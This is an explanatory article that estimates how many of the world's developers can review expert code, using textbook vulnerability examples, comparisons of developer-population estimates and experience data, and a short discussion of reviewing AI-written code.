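# How Many of the World's Software Developers Can Review Expert Code?

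## What does it take to review expert code?

Code review is the reading of someone else's proposed change to a program to judge whether the project should accept it. Most large programs grow through such changes. A developer alters some lines, writes a short description of their purpose, and sends both to one or more colleagues. Developers call this a pull request on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and a patch when working on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The reviewer reads a diff, which shows the old lines marked against the new ones, and comments on particular lines. The author replies or revises, often more than once. Finally, the reviewers either integrate the change into the project or discard it, according to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021).

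Code review is less formal than it used to be. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2025) traces it back to the code inspections of the 1970s, which were formal in-person meetings. Today's reviewers mostly work through a web tool, at times that suit them. Review is also mostly a side duty. The same researchers surveyed 100 professional developers at five companies, including SAP and Ericsson, and the median respondent spent about three hours a week on it. Everyone in the sample already took part in code review, so the figure can't show how many developers review code at all.

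A reviewer may check whether the code does what its author intended, whether it contains faults, and whether it fits the larger system. These checks require different knowledge. The reviewer can compare the code with its description to see whether it serves its purpose, but has to know the surrounding system to judge fit. Advinans' *What to look for in a code review*, a copy of Google's guide for reviewers, puts overall design first and has reviewers consider whether the change belongs in this codebase or in a separate library.

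The search for faults is open-ended because the reviewer has no list of the inputs, timings and attackers to consider. *Following Dragons* (2026), a paper on using reviewers' comments to steer automated testing, lists logic errors, unsafe assumptions and bad error handling among the problems reviewers routinely flag. It also cites analyses of reviews in OpenSSL, a cryptographic library, and PHP, a programming language for websites. Those reviewers discussed weaknesses (code that could turn into a security problem) 21 to 33 times as often as they directly mentioned a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Weaknesses may be more common, but it is also easier to sense that code is fragile than to work out how it breaks.

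Some organisations review code mainly for reasons other than finding faults. In its book on engineering practice, Google gives more weight to whether other engineers can understand a change, now and years later, than to whether the change is correct, and treats review as one of several layers of defence. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) adds training newcomers and spreading knowledge through a team. A review can therefore succeed by its team's standards and still miss a serious fault, which makes it hard to estimate how many people can find faults by counting reviewers.

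### Two short programs

Suppose a shop's website lets customers search their own past orders. The program builds a command for the database out of the customer's name and whatever the customer typed into the search box:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name
        + "' AND product = '" + typed + "'"
run(query)
```

If Ana types *lamp*, the database returns Ana's orders for lamps. Now suppose Ana types this instead:

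```
lamp' OR 'a'='a
```

The quotation mark after *lamp* closes the product name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. It looks for every order where the customer is Ana and the product is a lamp, or where the letter a equals the letter a. The last condition is always true, so Ana gets everybody's orders.

The example follows one in *CWE-89*, an entry in the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses. Developers call this vulnerability, meaning a fault that an attacker can exploit, SQL injection, after SQL, the language of database commands. The usual remedy is a parameterized query, in which the program sends the database a command with blanks and sends the typed text separately, so that the text can only fill a blank.

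Most trained developers can learn to spot this bug. They need to learn one rule, which is never to paste a user's text into a command, and the diff contains all the evidence. A reviewer who knows the rule doesn't need to know much about shops or the rest of the program.

Most developers could learn to spot SQL injection, but that doesn't mean they catch it. In their 2024 *Secure by Design Alert*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI complained that manufacturers were still shipping SQL injection faults, even though the problem had been widely known and effective fixes had been available for two decades. SQL injection ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, up from third a year earlier.

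The other program handles withdrawals from an account:

```
function withdraw(amount):
    if balance >= amount:
        balance = balance - amount
        pay_out(amount)
```

A bank's withdrawal function checks that the account holds enough money, subtracts the amount from the balance and pays out. The code is correct when read from top to bottom, but it can go wrong when the bank's server runs it in two threads. A thread is a sequence of steps that a program carries out alongside other sequences. Threads of one program share its memory, which here includes the balance.

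The line that subtracts the amount looks like a single action. The processor performs it as three: it reads the balance, does the subtraction, and writes the result back. Say the account holds 100, and two requests arrive almost together, for 80 and for 1. Both pass the check. Then this can happen:

| Step | Thread A (withdraws 80) | Thread B (withdraws 1) | Balance in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 100 | | 100 |
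| 2 | works out 20, then stalls | | 100 |
| 3 | | reads 100 | 100 |
| 4 | | works out 99 | 100 |
| 5 | writes 20 | | 20 |
| 6 | | writes 99 | 99 |

The customer has taken out 81 and should have 19 left, but the balance is 99. These figures come from MITRE's *CWE-362*, where the balance is stored in a database instead of in memory. Developers call this kind of fault a race condition because the result depends on which thread finishes first.

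Ordinary testing is unlikely to catch this fault. The function gives the right answer whenever requests run one after another, and fails only if one thread reads the balance between the other's read and write. MITRE warns that tests from outside the program will not detect a race if that gap is very narrow. It rates flooding the program with simultaneous requests, or inserting delays to widen the gap, as moderately effective, and rates some tools that analyse the compiled program higher. Google's guide, in the copy at Advinans, says that running the code rarely exposes these faults, so the author and reviewer both have to reason through them.

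Many ordinary developers would catch the fault as shown above, because it is a four-line textbook example accompanied by a paragraph of warning. A race in real code is harder to see because its parts are seldom together. The code that reads the balance and the code that changes it may be in different files, written years apart, and the diff may show only one of them.

The standard repair, a lock, is also not easy to check. Only one thread can hold the lock at a time, and each thread must take it before touching the balance. A lock in the new code doesn't protect the balance if an older function outside the diff changes the balance without taking the lock. MITRE also gives an example of a faulty function that tries to take a lock, uses the shared data, and releases the lock, but never checks whether the attempt to take it failed. A reviewer who had learned to "look for a lock" would approve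 this function. *Concurrency-oriented code reviews* (Duffy, 2008) describes a team that had a peer look closely at every change and still thought multithreaded code needed special consideration.

Expert code is code whose serious faults only a specialist in its area is likely to find by reading it. Operating-system kernels, cryptographic libraries and compilers (the programs that turn source code into machine instructions) contain a lot of it. The definition depends on what the reader needs to know, not on how long the code is or how much damage it could do. An order search that might leak a hospital's records would still not be expert code, but a withdrawal function in an otherwise ordinary website might be.

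A capable reviewer is a person likely to find the serious faults in a given kind of code, whatever their job title. Capable reviewers have to be counted separately for each kind of code, because someone who can follow six threads through a kernel may have no idea whether a cipher leaks its key. The count also depends on how likely a reviewer must be to find the faults. No exam sets that threshold, and a stricter one gives a smaller count.

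### What a headcount can confuse

It is easy to confuse having written code, reviewing it as part of a job, and having authority to approve changes with being able to find faults in it. Of the first three, having written code is the weakest evidence of that ability. An author can write a withdrawal function and see it pay out correctly without considering what happens when two threads run it at once. A reviewer has to consider the different orders in which the threads' steps could run, including those the author never saw.

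Having the job is only somewhat better evidence. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, surveyed 182 people who review code, without telling them at first that the subject was security. When asked an open question about what they focus on in a review, 9 mentioned security. When the questions turned to vulnerabilities, 111 said they always consider security. The number who actually do is presumably somewhere in between, because an open question captures only what comes to mind first, while a direct one encourages people to give the answer that makes them look good.

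The other answers help explain the gap. For 126 respondents, the company or project held developers responsible for security during review, but only 21 had security experts looking at their changes. The difficulty respondents named most often was lack of knowledge and training. One wrote that spotting vulnerabilities often takes a deep understanding of the code, which is "not really required of code reviewers". Braz and Bacchelli recruited through forums and their own contacts, so the proportions may not hold for developers in general. Still, the answers show that people can review code as part of their job, and take it seriously, without anyone having asked whether they can find vulnerabilities.

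Authority is a separate matter. A maintainer has the authority to accept changes into a project or part of it. Google requires three approvals. Another engineer, who can be anyone in the company, must agree that the code is understandable and does what its author claims. An owner of that part of the code must agree that it belongs there. Someone who has passed the company's training in the programming language must agree that the code follows good style. One person often gives all three, but the owner specifically considers whether the code will be hard to maintain and whether the team has the expertise to maintain it.

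Ownership can also be very broad or very narrow. In Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, files in the code's directories name the owners of each part. According to Chromium's *Code Reviews*, an asterisk in such a file makes every committer (anyone with permission to add code to the project) an owner. The project also keeps separate lists of people for special duties, such as reviewing the security of messages between the browser's processes. A count of "owners" would include both groups.

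Still, authority is probably the best visible sign. Google reports that authors who become particularly proficient in an area often end up as its owners, and an owner has usually seen a great many changes to the same code. Ownership therefore indicates familiarity with the code, but only a test of fault-finding can establish whether an owner would notice a race condition in it.

### Why AI-written code makes this pressing

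When specialists wrote expert code, at least one person understood it before review began, and the reviewer provided a second check. When an AI system writes the code, the reviewer may be the first person to understand it, or the first who had the chance to. This is no longer rare. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

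Why should such code be harder to review? Agarwal and colleagues looked for the reasons that working developers give, in a sample of 3,100 engineering articles and Reddit threads. Volume comes up constantly, since a developer with AI tools can produce far more code while the number of reviewers stays the same. Another complaint is polish. AI-written code tends to look clean and idiomatic, and reviewers relax when code looks professional, so the clumsiness that might once have prompted a second look is gone. (The withdrawal function is a tidy piece of code.)

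Developers also miss having an author to question. A reviewer could ask a human colleague whether two requests might ever run at once, and at least learn whether the colleague had considered it. A reviewer of AI-written code can question the model, but its explanation may not match whatever produced the code, so the reviewer has to work out the intention from the code itself. All of this evidence is testimony, much of it from enthusiasts and vendors. Agarwal and colleagues build a causal theory on it, which they present as a proposal for others to test.

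AI safety researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose output is too large or too difficult for people to check unaided. Amodei and colleagues described it in 2016 as making effective use of limited human oversight. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues emphasized systems that might outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires.

Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of code to overwhelm reviewers long before AI systems write code that experts can't understand. That seems right for ordinary code. The two limits are harder to separate for expert code, because if only a few hundred people can read some kind of code well, a modest increase in volume is enough to overwhelm them, even if they can understand each change.

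It is hard to estimate how many developers can check the hardest code. Industry surveys put the total number of developers at roughly 20 to 50 million, and Dorner and colleagues point out that there is no comprehensive list from which to sample even the professionals among them.

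## How many software developers are there?

Published estimates of how many people develop software range from about 21 million to 48 million. GitHub has several times that many accounts.

The highest estimate comes from the market research firm SlashData, whose *Global Developer Population* puts the total at 48.4 million for the third quarter of 2025. SlashData was still using that figure in March 2026 (Georgakopoulos, *14 software developer trends & insights you need to know*, 2026). Roughly three quarters of developers are professionals. SlashData's *There are 47.2 million developers in the world* (2025), a webinar transcript, puts the number of professionals at 36.5 million at the start of 2025.

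*Developer Ecosystem Data Playground*, from the programming tools company JetBrains, gives a much lower number, 20.8 million professional developers in 2025. *Global Developer Growth and AI Adoption*, an undated page from Evans Data, another research firm, gives a number in between, 27 million.

The largest figures come from GitHub and its owner, Microsoft. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025), an annual report on activity on the site, counts more than 180 million "developers". Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that GitHub had 225 million users.

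| Source | Total | Date | Who counts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlashData | 48.4 million | Q3 2025 | Anyone involved in a software project in any capacity | Account numbers and US and EU employment data, combined with a survey |
| SlashData, professionals only | 36.5 million | Early 2025 | The professional part of the same population | The same |
| Evans Data | 27 million | Undated | No definition given with the figure | Proprietary statistical model and a survey |
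| JetBrains | 20.8 million | 2025 | People in programming and related occupations | Official employment statistics, projected forward |
| GitHub | Over 180 million | October 2025 | Individual accounts | Registrations |
| Microsoft | 225 million | July 2026 | GitHub users | Registrations |

Most of these organisations count developers to help companies estimate the size of a market. SlashData invites readers to use its total in sales pitches and board presentations. A wide definition suits that purpose, because a designer who occasionally edits a web page might buy a tool for doing so. It is less useful for estimating how many people could judge a change to an operating-system kernel.

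### How JetBrains gets from official statistics to a world total

JetBrains starts with employment statistics from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, and from national agencies such as Statistics Canada. It leaves out students and hobbyists, because it doesn't have good enough data on them. For each country, it divides the number of developers by the number of inhabitants:

```
density = developers / population
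```

Governments publish these statistics late, so JetBrains projects the density forward. It normally assumes that the density keeps changing at the same rate, but if the latest official figure is too old, it assumes no change. It then multiplies the projected density by the United Nations' latest estimate of the country's population.

An invented country of 10 million people has 100,000 developers in 2021, 110,000 in 2022 and 120,000 in 2023. The density rises from 1.0% to 1.2%, or 0.1 percentage points a year, so a straight-line trend reaches 1.4% in 2025. If the population has grown to 10.2 million by then, the trend gives an estimate of 142,800 developers, while holding the density at 1.2% gives 122,400. Even with an agreed definition of a developer, the choice between a trend and a constant changes the estimate by about 20,000 people.

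Some countries have no usable data. For these, JetBrains calculates the average density of developers in each of the other countries in the region and takes the 10% quantile, the value that only about a tenth of them fall below. Suppose eleven countries in the region have data, and the lowest density is 0.2%, the next is 0.3%, and the middle one is 0.8%. The 10% quantile of eleven values is the second lowest, so a country with no data and 20 million people gets an estimate of 60,000 developers. Using the middle value would have given 160,000.

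JetBrains presumably chose a low value deliberately, since a country that doesn't publish such statistics probably has a small software industry too. But it will undercount developers in any country that has a large software industry and doesn't publish them.

JetBrains also tested its model on past years and found that the true values differed from the forecasts by 14% on average. If the 2025 world total were wrong by the same proportion, the real number would be between about 18 and 24 million. The world total may be more accurate, because an overestimate for one country can offset an underestimate for another. But JetBrains can only test a forecast where an official figure later appears, so the 14% doesn't include errors for countries whose numbers it estimated from their neighbours. It also doesn't include errors that arise if the official categories contain the wrong people.

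### Who is in the official categories?

Countries define programmers differently, so JetBrains uses the official occupations that come closest in each one. Its American list has ten, including the expected computer programmers, web developers, software testers and two kinds of software developer. The other five are database administrators, database architects, data scientists, statisticians and operations research analysts, who use mathematics to plan things like delivery routes.

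Most of these people write some code. A statistician might write a few hundred lines to analyse a drug trial, run them, and publish the result. Mistakes in that code can do real harm, but writing it gives little practice in thinking about two threads that withdraw money from an account at the same moment. (A database administrator might do better than many web developers on that one, since a busy database handles simultaneous requests all day.)

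The list also omits information security analysts, who protect an organisation's computer systems, and university teachers. The total may therefore exclude security auditors and professors of cryptography, even though it includes statisticians.

American employment data show how much the count depends on which occupations are included. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.71 million people working as software developers in 2025, according to *不写代码的人，正在涌入GitHub* ("People who don't write code are pouring into GitHub", 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark). JetBrains lists China, the United States and India, in that order, as the countries with the most professional developers, and puts India at about 2.8 million. If the list runs from largest to smallest, JetBrains counts at least a million more professionals in the United States than the Bureau counts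 software developers. That seems roughly the difference one should expect from adding testers, web developers, database staff and data scientists, which American statistics count separately.

### How SlashData counts

SlashData relies much more on surveys. Twice a year it surveys more than 10,000 developers, whom it finds through dozens of channels so that no one region or technology dominates. It then gives more weight to answers from underrepresented groups and combines the results with employment statistics from the United States and the European Union and the number of accounts on GitHub and on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. It avoids page views, downloads and internet addresses because a developer who tests a program on four machines can look like four developers.

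In the 2025 webinar, SlashData's research director, Kostas Korakitis, added that the firm uses its survey to measure how developers are spread around the world, rather than assuming other regions resemble the United States or Europe.

The simplest way to combine employment data with a survey would be to divide the number of professional developers in a group of countries by those countries' share of the survey's professionals. If official statistics show 4 million developers in the group, and 25% of the survey's professionals live there after weighting, the estimated world total would be 16 million. If the next survey finds only 20% there, the same 4 million developers would imply a world total of 20 million.

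SlashData's procedure has more parts than this, but any method that estimates an unknown whole from a known part has the same weakness. In the example, the extra 4 million developers may be people in other countries who took up the work. But if the weighting doesn't fully correct for changes in the survey's reach, they may also be developers who were already there and whom earlier surveys missed.

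Korakitis said that the survey uses "developer" for anyone involved in software development projects in any capacity, which can include a project manager who never opens a source file. The question of who counts as a developer had come up because of visual tools, which let people assemble a program from ready-made blocks without writing code. SlashData estimates that the number of people using these tools rose from 5 million in 2022 to almost 9 million in 2025, and Korakitis saw this as widening the meaning of the word.

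Evans Data's estimate of 27 million is harder to assess because the firm keeps its model private. Its *Worldwide Developer Population Report* (2025) describes four phases, in which analysts gather existing data, use a computer model to find the variables that best predict the number of developers in each country, test the results, and publish them. Without knowing the variables or how the firm defines a developer, an outsider can't tell whether 27 million is a better estimate than JetBrains' 20.8 million or is just based on a slightly broader definition.

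### Why the two counts of professionals differ

SlashData has almost 16 million more professional developers than JetBrains, a difference of 75%. JetBrains' stated error is much too small to explain this.

Different definitions explain part of the gap between the counts. Employment statisticians generally classify each worker by one main occupation. They count a factory engineer who programs the machines every Friday as an engineer, and a marketing manager who builds order forms in a visual tool as a manager. Both fit SlashData's description of a developer because they take part in software projects at work. SlashData counts nearly 4 million developers in manufacturing alone.

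SlashData estimates that North America has about 9.5 million developers, including amateurs. If the share of professionals is the same as in the rest of the world, about 7.3 million are professionals, far more than the 1.71 million software developers the Bureau counts in the United States. Canada has only about an eighth of the US population, so it can't account for much of the difference. Even counting all ten occupations on JetBrains' list would probably leave several million people who either work in other jobs or were overcounted by SlashData.

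But the definitions can't explain the whole gap, because it used to be much smaller. In 2022, SlashData estimated that there were 21.8 million professionals, 26% more than JetBrains's 17.3 million. If SlashData's wider definition still added 26%, its 2025 figure would have been about 26 million. It reported 36.5 million, so something else must account for the other 10 million.

| Professional developers | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
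|---|---|---|---|
| SlashData | 21.8 million | 36.5 million | 67% |
| JetBrains | 17.3 million | 20.8 million | 20% |
| Difference | 4.5 million | 15.7 million | |

SlashData reports 70% growth in its estimate of the number of developers. JetBrains' series, the closest thing to a worldwide check based on employment statistics, shows less than a third as much growth.

This check is imperfect because JetBrains projects recent years along straight lines, so it would miss the start of a sudden boom. But a boom that added two thirds to the profession in three years should have appeared by now in the official figures for at least some large countries, and therefore in the model's estimates.

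A more likely explanation is that many people outside the official occupations started taking part in software projects. The 4 million new users of visual tools suggest this, although some of them were surely developers already. SlashData's figures by age are also consistent with it. Its total, which includes amateurs, grew by about 16 million, but its percentages imply that the number aged 18 to 24 rose by only about a million. If the growth had come mainly from graduates entering the profession, we would expect more of it among the young. People in their thirties and forties who started building software while working in other jobs would produce this pattern.

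The survey may also have started reaching different people. More than half of the growth in SlashData's total came from South Asia, Greater China and South America, where the firm relies on its survey to estimate the number of developers. Its figure for Greater China rose from 2.4 million in 2022 to 5.8 million in 2025. China's software industry has certainly grown, but a 140% increase in developers in that time would be remarkable for any large country. The figure could have risen by the same amount if the survey found Chinese developers more easily in 2025 than in 2022.

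The published figures don't show how much each explanation contributes. SlashData's total may be a fair estimate of how many people are involved in making software in some way. JetBrains' 20.8 million is a better starting point for the number who program for a living, because its definition is narrower and anyone can follow the arithmetic. SlashData's 67% growth figure doesn't measure growth in the number of people who could review code.

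Growth in SlashData's estimate has since slowed. The total rose by 21% between 2023 and 2024, by 10% the following year, and by only 1.2 million between early 2025 and the third quarter of that year. Korakitis thought the number of developers might stop growing within a year or two.

### Why accounts are not people

In 2021, GitHub defined developers as "individual accounts on GitHub, regardless of their activity". GitHub's *Developers*, a page of statistics by country, uses a slightly stricter definition that excludes bots and accounts GitHub has flagged as spam, but still includes accounts that may no longer be active.

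GitHub's account total can overstate the number of developers, because anyone can open an account for free and has little reason to close it. A student who opens an account for a course and never uses it again is still counted, and a developer with separate accounts for home and work is counted twice. When GitHub had only 40 million accounts, Computerworld quoted the analyst Lawrence Hecht, who was struck by how many went inactive within a month of their creation. The article's author also had an account, despite being "hardly a developer".

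The count can also miss programmers whose employers keep their code on private servers, because they may never have needed a GitHub account. This is probably more common in banks and defence companies than in start-ups.

India has far more GitHub accounts than professional developers. GitHub reported that India added more than 5 million developers in one year, over 14% of all new accounts. JetBrains estimates that India has about 2.8 million professional developers in total. Even if all of those professionals had opened a new account that year, more than 2 million new accounts would be left over. Many of those may well belong to students who will become professionals later.

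The worldwide figures have diverged in the same way. heise's *GitHub* (2025) reported that GitHub gained more than 36 million users in the year to October 2025. It gained about 45 million more in the next nine months, based on Microsoft's total. JetBrains' count of professional developers grew by 1.2 million between 2024 and 2025.

It isn't clear who the new users are. 极客公园 looked at popular projects on GitHub and found many that have little to do with programming. One is a collection of some 370,000 classical Chinese poems, though it also serves as a data source for poetry apps. Another is a library of prompts, the instructions people type into AI chatbots, with almost no runnable code. A guide to living longer and wasting less money collected 27,000 stars, GitHub's version of likes, in under a month. A handful of popular projects is too few to establish what 225 million accounts are used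 for. In an earlier report quoted in the article, GitHub said it could see AI raising interest in software development but couldn't completely explain the surge in its data.

This also matters for SlashData's estimate because GitHub accounts are one of its inputs. The more accounts belong to people who don't develop software, the more SlashData has to correct for with its survey.

### Builders

In the third quarter of 2026, SlashData began surveying people it calls builders. *The Rise of the Builder* (Bollmann-Dodd, 2026) defines them as people without traditional developer experience or backgrounds who use AI tools to build applications or services. Some make software for themselves, some to improve how they do their jobs, and some for the public. SlashData had no count of them when it launched the survey.

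There may be a great many software developers. Lovable, a service that turns a written description into a working app, says that 80% of its users have no technical background, according to 极客公园. GitHub's summary of its *Octoverse* (2026), published in October, describes a record year of growth that reached "every kind of builder".

Builders are developers on a literal reading of SlashData's definition. For example, a nurse who describes a shift-planning app to an AI tool, tries the result, and asks for changes until it works has been involved in a software project. Bollmann-Dodd calls builders an emerging segment of the wider developer ecosystem, not a replacement for traditional developers. This leaves open whether SlashData will add them to its headline total.

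If SlashData counts builders as developers, its total could rise by millions without any increase in the number of people who can read a diff. If it keeps the two groups separate, it will have trouble deciding who belongs in each. A marketing manager who built order forms in a visual tool in 2024 counted as a developer, but might count as a builder for making the same forms with an AI tool in 2026. SlashData plans to study where the groups overlap, and whether its totals after 2026 can be compared with earlier ones depends on what it finds.

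Including builders also makes the total a less reliable guide to how many people can read code. Until recently, people who had made a working program had usually read some code, if only to find out why it failed. Users of visual tools were already an exception, and AI tools have made that exception much larger. A nurse can now finish an app without reading any of its code. Builders therefore increase the amount of code that someone might need to check without increasing the number of people who can check it.

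### What the totals can't show

JetBrains relies on government occupation data, SlashData on what developers say about themselves, and GitHub on sign-ups. None of them tests whether developers can find faults in code.

SlashData estimates that 16.3 million people used C++ in 2025, up from 9.4 million three years earlier. Much demanding software, including web browsers and compilers, is written in C++, but the estimate is of users, not of people who could review such software. It may include students who have written only one exercise in the language.

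JetBrains sizes its language groups by a simple rule:

```
size of group = share of survey respondents in the group × all developers
```

The estimate comes from asking respondents which languages they have used in the past 12 months and applying the resulting share to the whole population. This method works well enough for a group as big as Python programmers, but it fails for very small groups even when respondents answer honestly.

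Suppose that 2,000 people in the world could reliably review some part of an operating-system kernel. That is one in 23,600 of the world's 47.2 million developers, so a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none of them. JetBrains' survey of 30,000 people, drawn from a smaller population, might contain about three. That is far too few for a reliable estimate, and careless answers would outnumber them. In a survey of SlashData's size, each respondent represents about 4,700 developers. If one respondent in a thousand ticked the wrong box, the ten mistaken answers would add 47,000 people to the estimated number of kernel reviewers.

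## How many developers are senior, and how many review code?

Of the world's roughly 21 million professional developers, perhaps 12 to 14 million review code at work, and perhaps 3 to 4.5 million have more than 16 years' experience. Both ranges are rough because they are extrapolations from one country, India.

JetBrains breaks its count of professional developers down by country, and then by age, experience and task. India is a useful case because it has so many developers, and also because its workforce is unusually young, which shows how far wrong a simple extrapolation can go. These are the Indian figures from the last two editions:

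| Professional developers in India | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,569,000 | 2,846,000 |
| Review code | 1,577,000 (61%) | 1,916,000 (67%) |
| 16+ years' experience | 161,000 (6%) | 244,000 (9%) |
| Aged under 30 | 1,719,000 (67%) | 1,682,000 (59%) |
| Aged 40 or over | 224,000 (9%) | 269,000 (9%) |

Each percentage is the group divided by the total for that year. For 2024:

```
review code:            1,577,000 / 2,569,000 = 61%
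16+ years' experience:    161,000 / 2,569,000 =  6%
```

The reviewers are people who list code review among their work activities, so someone who glances at a colleague's change once a month counts the same as someone who reads difficult changes all day. Everyone in the Indian total also reports programming, so JetBrains has probably left out people who read code for a living but don't write it, such as some security auditors.

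The number of Indian developers with 11 or more years' experience grew suspiciously fast, from 407,000 in 2024 to 703,000 in 2025, an increase of 296,000. Almost all the newcomers should have come from the 559,000 developers who had 6 to 10 years' experience in 2024. If they were spread evenly over those five years, only about 112,000 of them would have reached 11 years by 2025. Some developers may have moved back to India from abroad, but the survey more likely reached a different mix of people.

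### From India to the world

If India's 6% held everywhere, the world would have had 1.2 million developers with 16 or more years' experience in 2024. India's 9% for 2025 would give 1.8 million. Both estimates are almost certainly too low, because India's developers are younger than average and have had less time to gain experience. In 2025, 59% of India's professional developers were under 30, compared with 39% worldwide, and only 9% were 40 or over, compared with 24%.

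One way to correct for this is to compare the number of experienced developers with the number of older ones, and assume that the ratio is the same elsewhere:

```
2024: 161,000 / 224,000 × 4.4 million = 3.2 million
2025: 244,000 / 269,000 × 5.0 million = 4.5 million
```

The last number before each equals sign is JetBrains' worldwide count of professional developers aged 40 or over. This method probably gives too high a figure, because some of India's experienced developers are in their late thirties, an age group that is relatively large there. Using developers aged 35 or over instead gives 3.0 million for 2024 and 3.5 million for 2025. Those figures are probably too low, because the world's developers in that age group are older on average than India's.

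Hardly anyone under 35 has 16 years of professional experience, and JetBrains counts 8.4 million professional developers aged 35 or over, so probably not many more than 8.4 million developers have that much experience.

The number of reviewers is harder to correct. Applying India's shares worldwide gives 12 million reviewers in 2024 and 14 million in 2025. These figures would be too low if older developers review more than younger ones, which they may, but reviewing also depends on the employer. Every engineer at Google reviews code, and the company says the practice is far from universal elsewhere. A country full of small firms that skip review could have many experienced developers but few reviewers.

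### Surveys of people who volunteer

Respondents to other surveys have far more experience. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025), 37% of respondents had been coding for more than 15 years. In State of JS (2025), a survey of people who use the web programming language JavaScript, about 32% of those who answered the question had been developers for 15 years or more.

| Survey | What it asked | Share with about 15 years or more |
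|---|---|---|
| JetBrains, India, 2024 | Professional experience | 6% |
| JetBrains, India, 2025 | Professional experience | 9% |
| State of JS, 2025 | Experience as a developer | 32% |
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | Years coding | 37% |

Part of the difference comes from asking about years coding, which can include years at school. A 30-year-old who wrote a first program at 14 has been coding for 16 years but may have worked as a developer for eight. Students also made up 11% of Stack Overflow's respondents.

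The bigger problem is who answers the survey. Stack Overflow recruited mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list, and acknowledges that its most engaged users were more likely to notice the invitation. Of the respondents who said how long they had used the site, 76% had used it for six years or more. India supplied 7% of the sample, about half its share in JetBrains' count of professional developers. China, which has the most professional developers by that count, wasn't among the ten countries with the most respondents.

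Stack Overflow's 37% would be 7.7 million of JetBrains' 20.8 million professional developers. If the 37% referred to professional experience, more than nine in ten developers over 35 would need to have worked as developers since about age 20, which is unlikely because so many people change careers.

Even two surveys of web developers can differ a lot in their respondents' ages. In State of CSS (2026), which covers the language that controls how web pages look, 40% of the respondents who gave their age were 40 or over, compared with 24% in State of JS. The people who style web pages are often the same people who program them, so the surveys probably attracted different groups of developers.

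JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2025* does more to correct its sample. It used 24,534 responses, after removing those that seemed careless or contradictory, such as a respondent aged 18 to 20 reporting more than 16 years' professional experience. It then weighted the responses by region, employment status, programming language and use of JetBrains products. Respondents who came through paid advertisements and referrals serve as the baseline because they are less likely to be JetBrains customers already.

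The weighting doesn't include experience, though, so if experienced developers are less likely to click on an advertisement and spend half an hour answering questions, it won't correct for their absence. The samples may also be too small. JetBrains collects at least 300 responses from these outside sources in each region, and it counts India as its own region. In a sample of 300, 19 people rounds to 6% and 26 rounds to 9%, so seven respondents could account for the whole rise in India's experienced developers. The Indian sample may well have been larger, but it would have to be much larger for a difference of two or three percentage points to be meaningful.

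Newer data may not answer either question. Stack Overflow's survey had 49,009 responses in 2025, but its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) had only 30,903. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the 2026 survey also stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, so it had to count people who create code as a primary part of their job instead. A senior engineer who now spends most of the day reviewing code might reasonably say that creating it is not a primary part of the job, and so would not be counted.

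### Job titles and grades

Many large technology companies rank their engineers by grade, with titles such as senior, staff and principal. A senior engineer can usually run a substantial project without much supervision. There are far fewer staff and principal engineers, who typically make technical decisions that affect several teams. Each company sets its own standard for promotion, so the share of engineers at each grade in one company is weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

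The grades also depend on more than reading code well. *Knowledge Sharing*, a chapter of *Software Engineering at Google*, describes the criteria for Google's job levels but not how many engineers reach each one. Google expects wider influence from more senior engineers. At the top, examples of leadership include mentoring junior staff, teaching, and supporting other engineers through code and design reviews. An engineer could be excellent at most of this but only average at spotting a race condition.

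Self-reported senior titles are more common, and they tend to overstate seniority. JetBrains counts 483,000 team leads in India and 488,000 architects, who plan the overall structure of software. Only 244,000 Indian developers have 16 or more years' experience, so at least half of the architects have less. The number of architects also rose 40% in a year, while the number of professional developers rose 11%.

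About 17% of Indian developers are architects by this count, compared with 6% of respondents to Stack Overflow's survey, who have generally been coding for much longer. Part of the gap exists because JetBrains' respondents could hold several titles. But a count of senior developers based on these titles would still be hard to defend, because it would make the less experienced group look almost three times as senior.

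### Google's readability certificate

Google has something closer to a qualification for reviewers. It requires three approvals for a change, and the one for style has to come from someone with "readability" in the programming language. Besides style, readability covers code structure, the use of common libraries, documentation, and test coverage.

The system began with Craig Silverstein, Google's third employee, who sat down with each new hire and went through their first major change line by line, commenting on everything down to the spacing. When Google grew too large for this, volunteers took over.

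An engineer who wants the certificate now sends code changes from their ordinary work to a central group of readability reviewers. The reviewers comment on anything that falls short of Google's standards for the language, and the engineer revises the code. The comments become fewer as the engineer learns the standards, until the group grants the certificate. A certified engineer can approve other people's changes for readability and no longer needs that approval for their own. The certificate covers one language, so an engineer certified in Java still needs someone else's readability approval for C++.

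According to Google, 1 to 2% of its engineers are readability reviewers, the volunteers who decide whether others get the certificate. The share of engineers who hold the certificate must be larger, since only holders can volunteer. At any given time, about 20% of engineers are either reviewers or authors working towards the certificate.

In another chapter of the book, *Measuring Engineering Productivity*, Jaspan puts the number of readability reviewers in the hundreds, which fits a company with tens of thousands of engineers.

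Google needs only enough readability reviewers to teach its other engineers, so their 1 to 2% share depends on how many people want the certificate and how many volunteer to help them. It would probably fall if Google stopped hiring. The share therefore doesn't measure how many engineers at a strong company are really good reviewers. Applying it to JetBrains' count of 20.8 million professionals would give 200,000 to 400,000 people, but that isn't a sound estimate of the number of really good reviewers.

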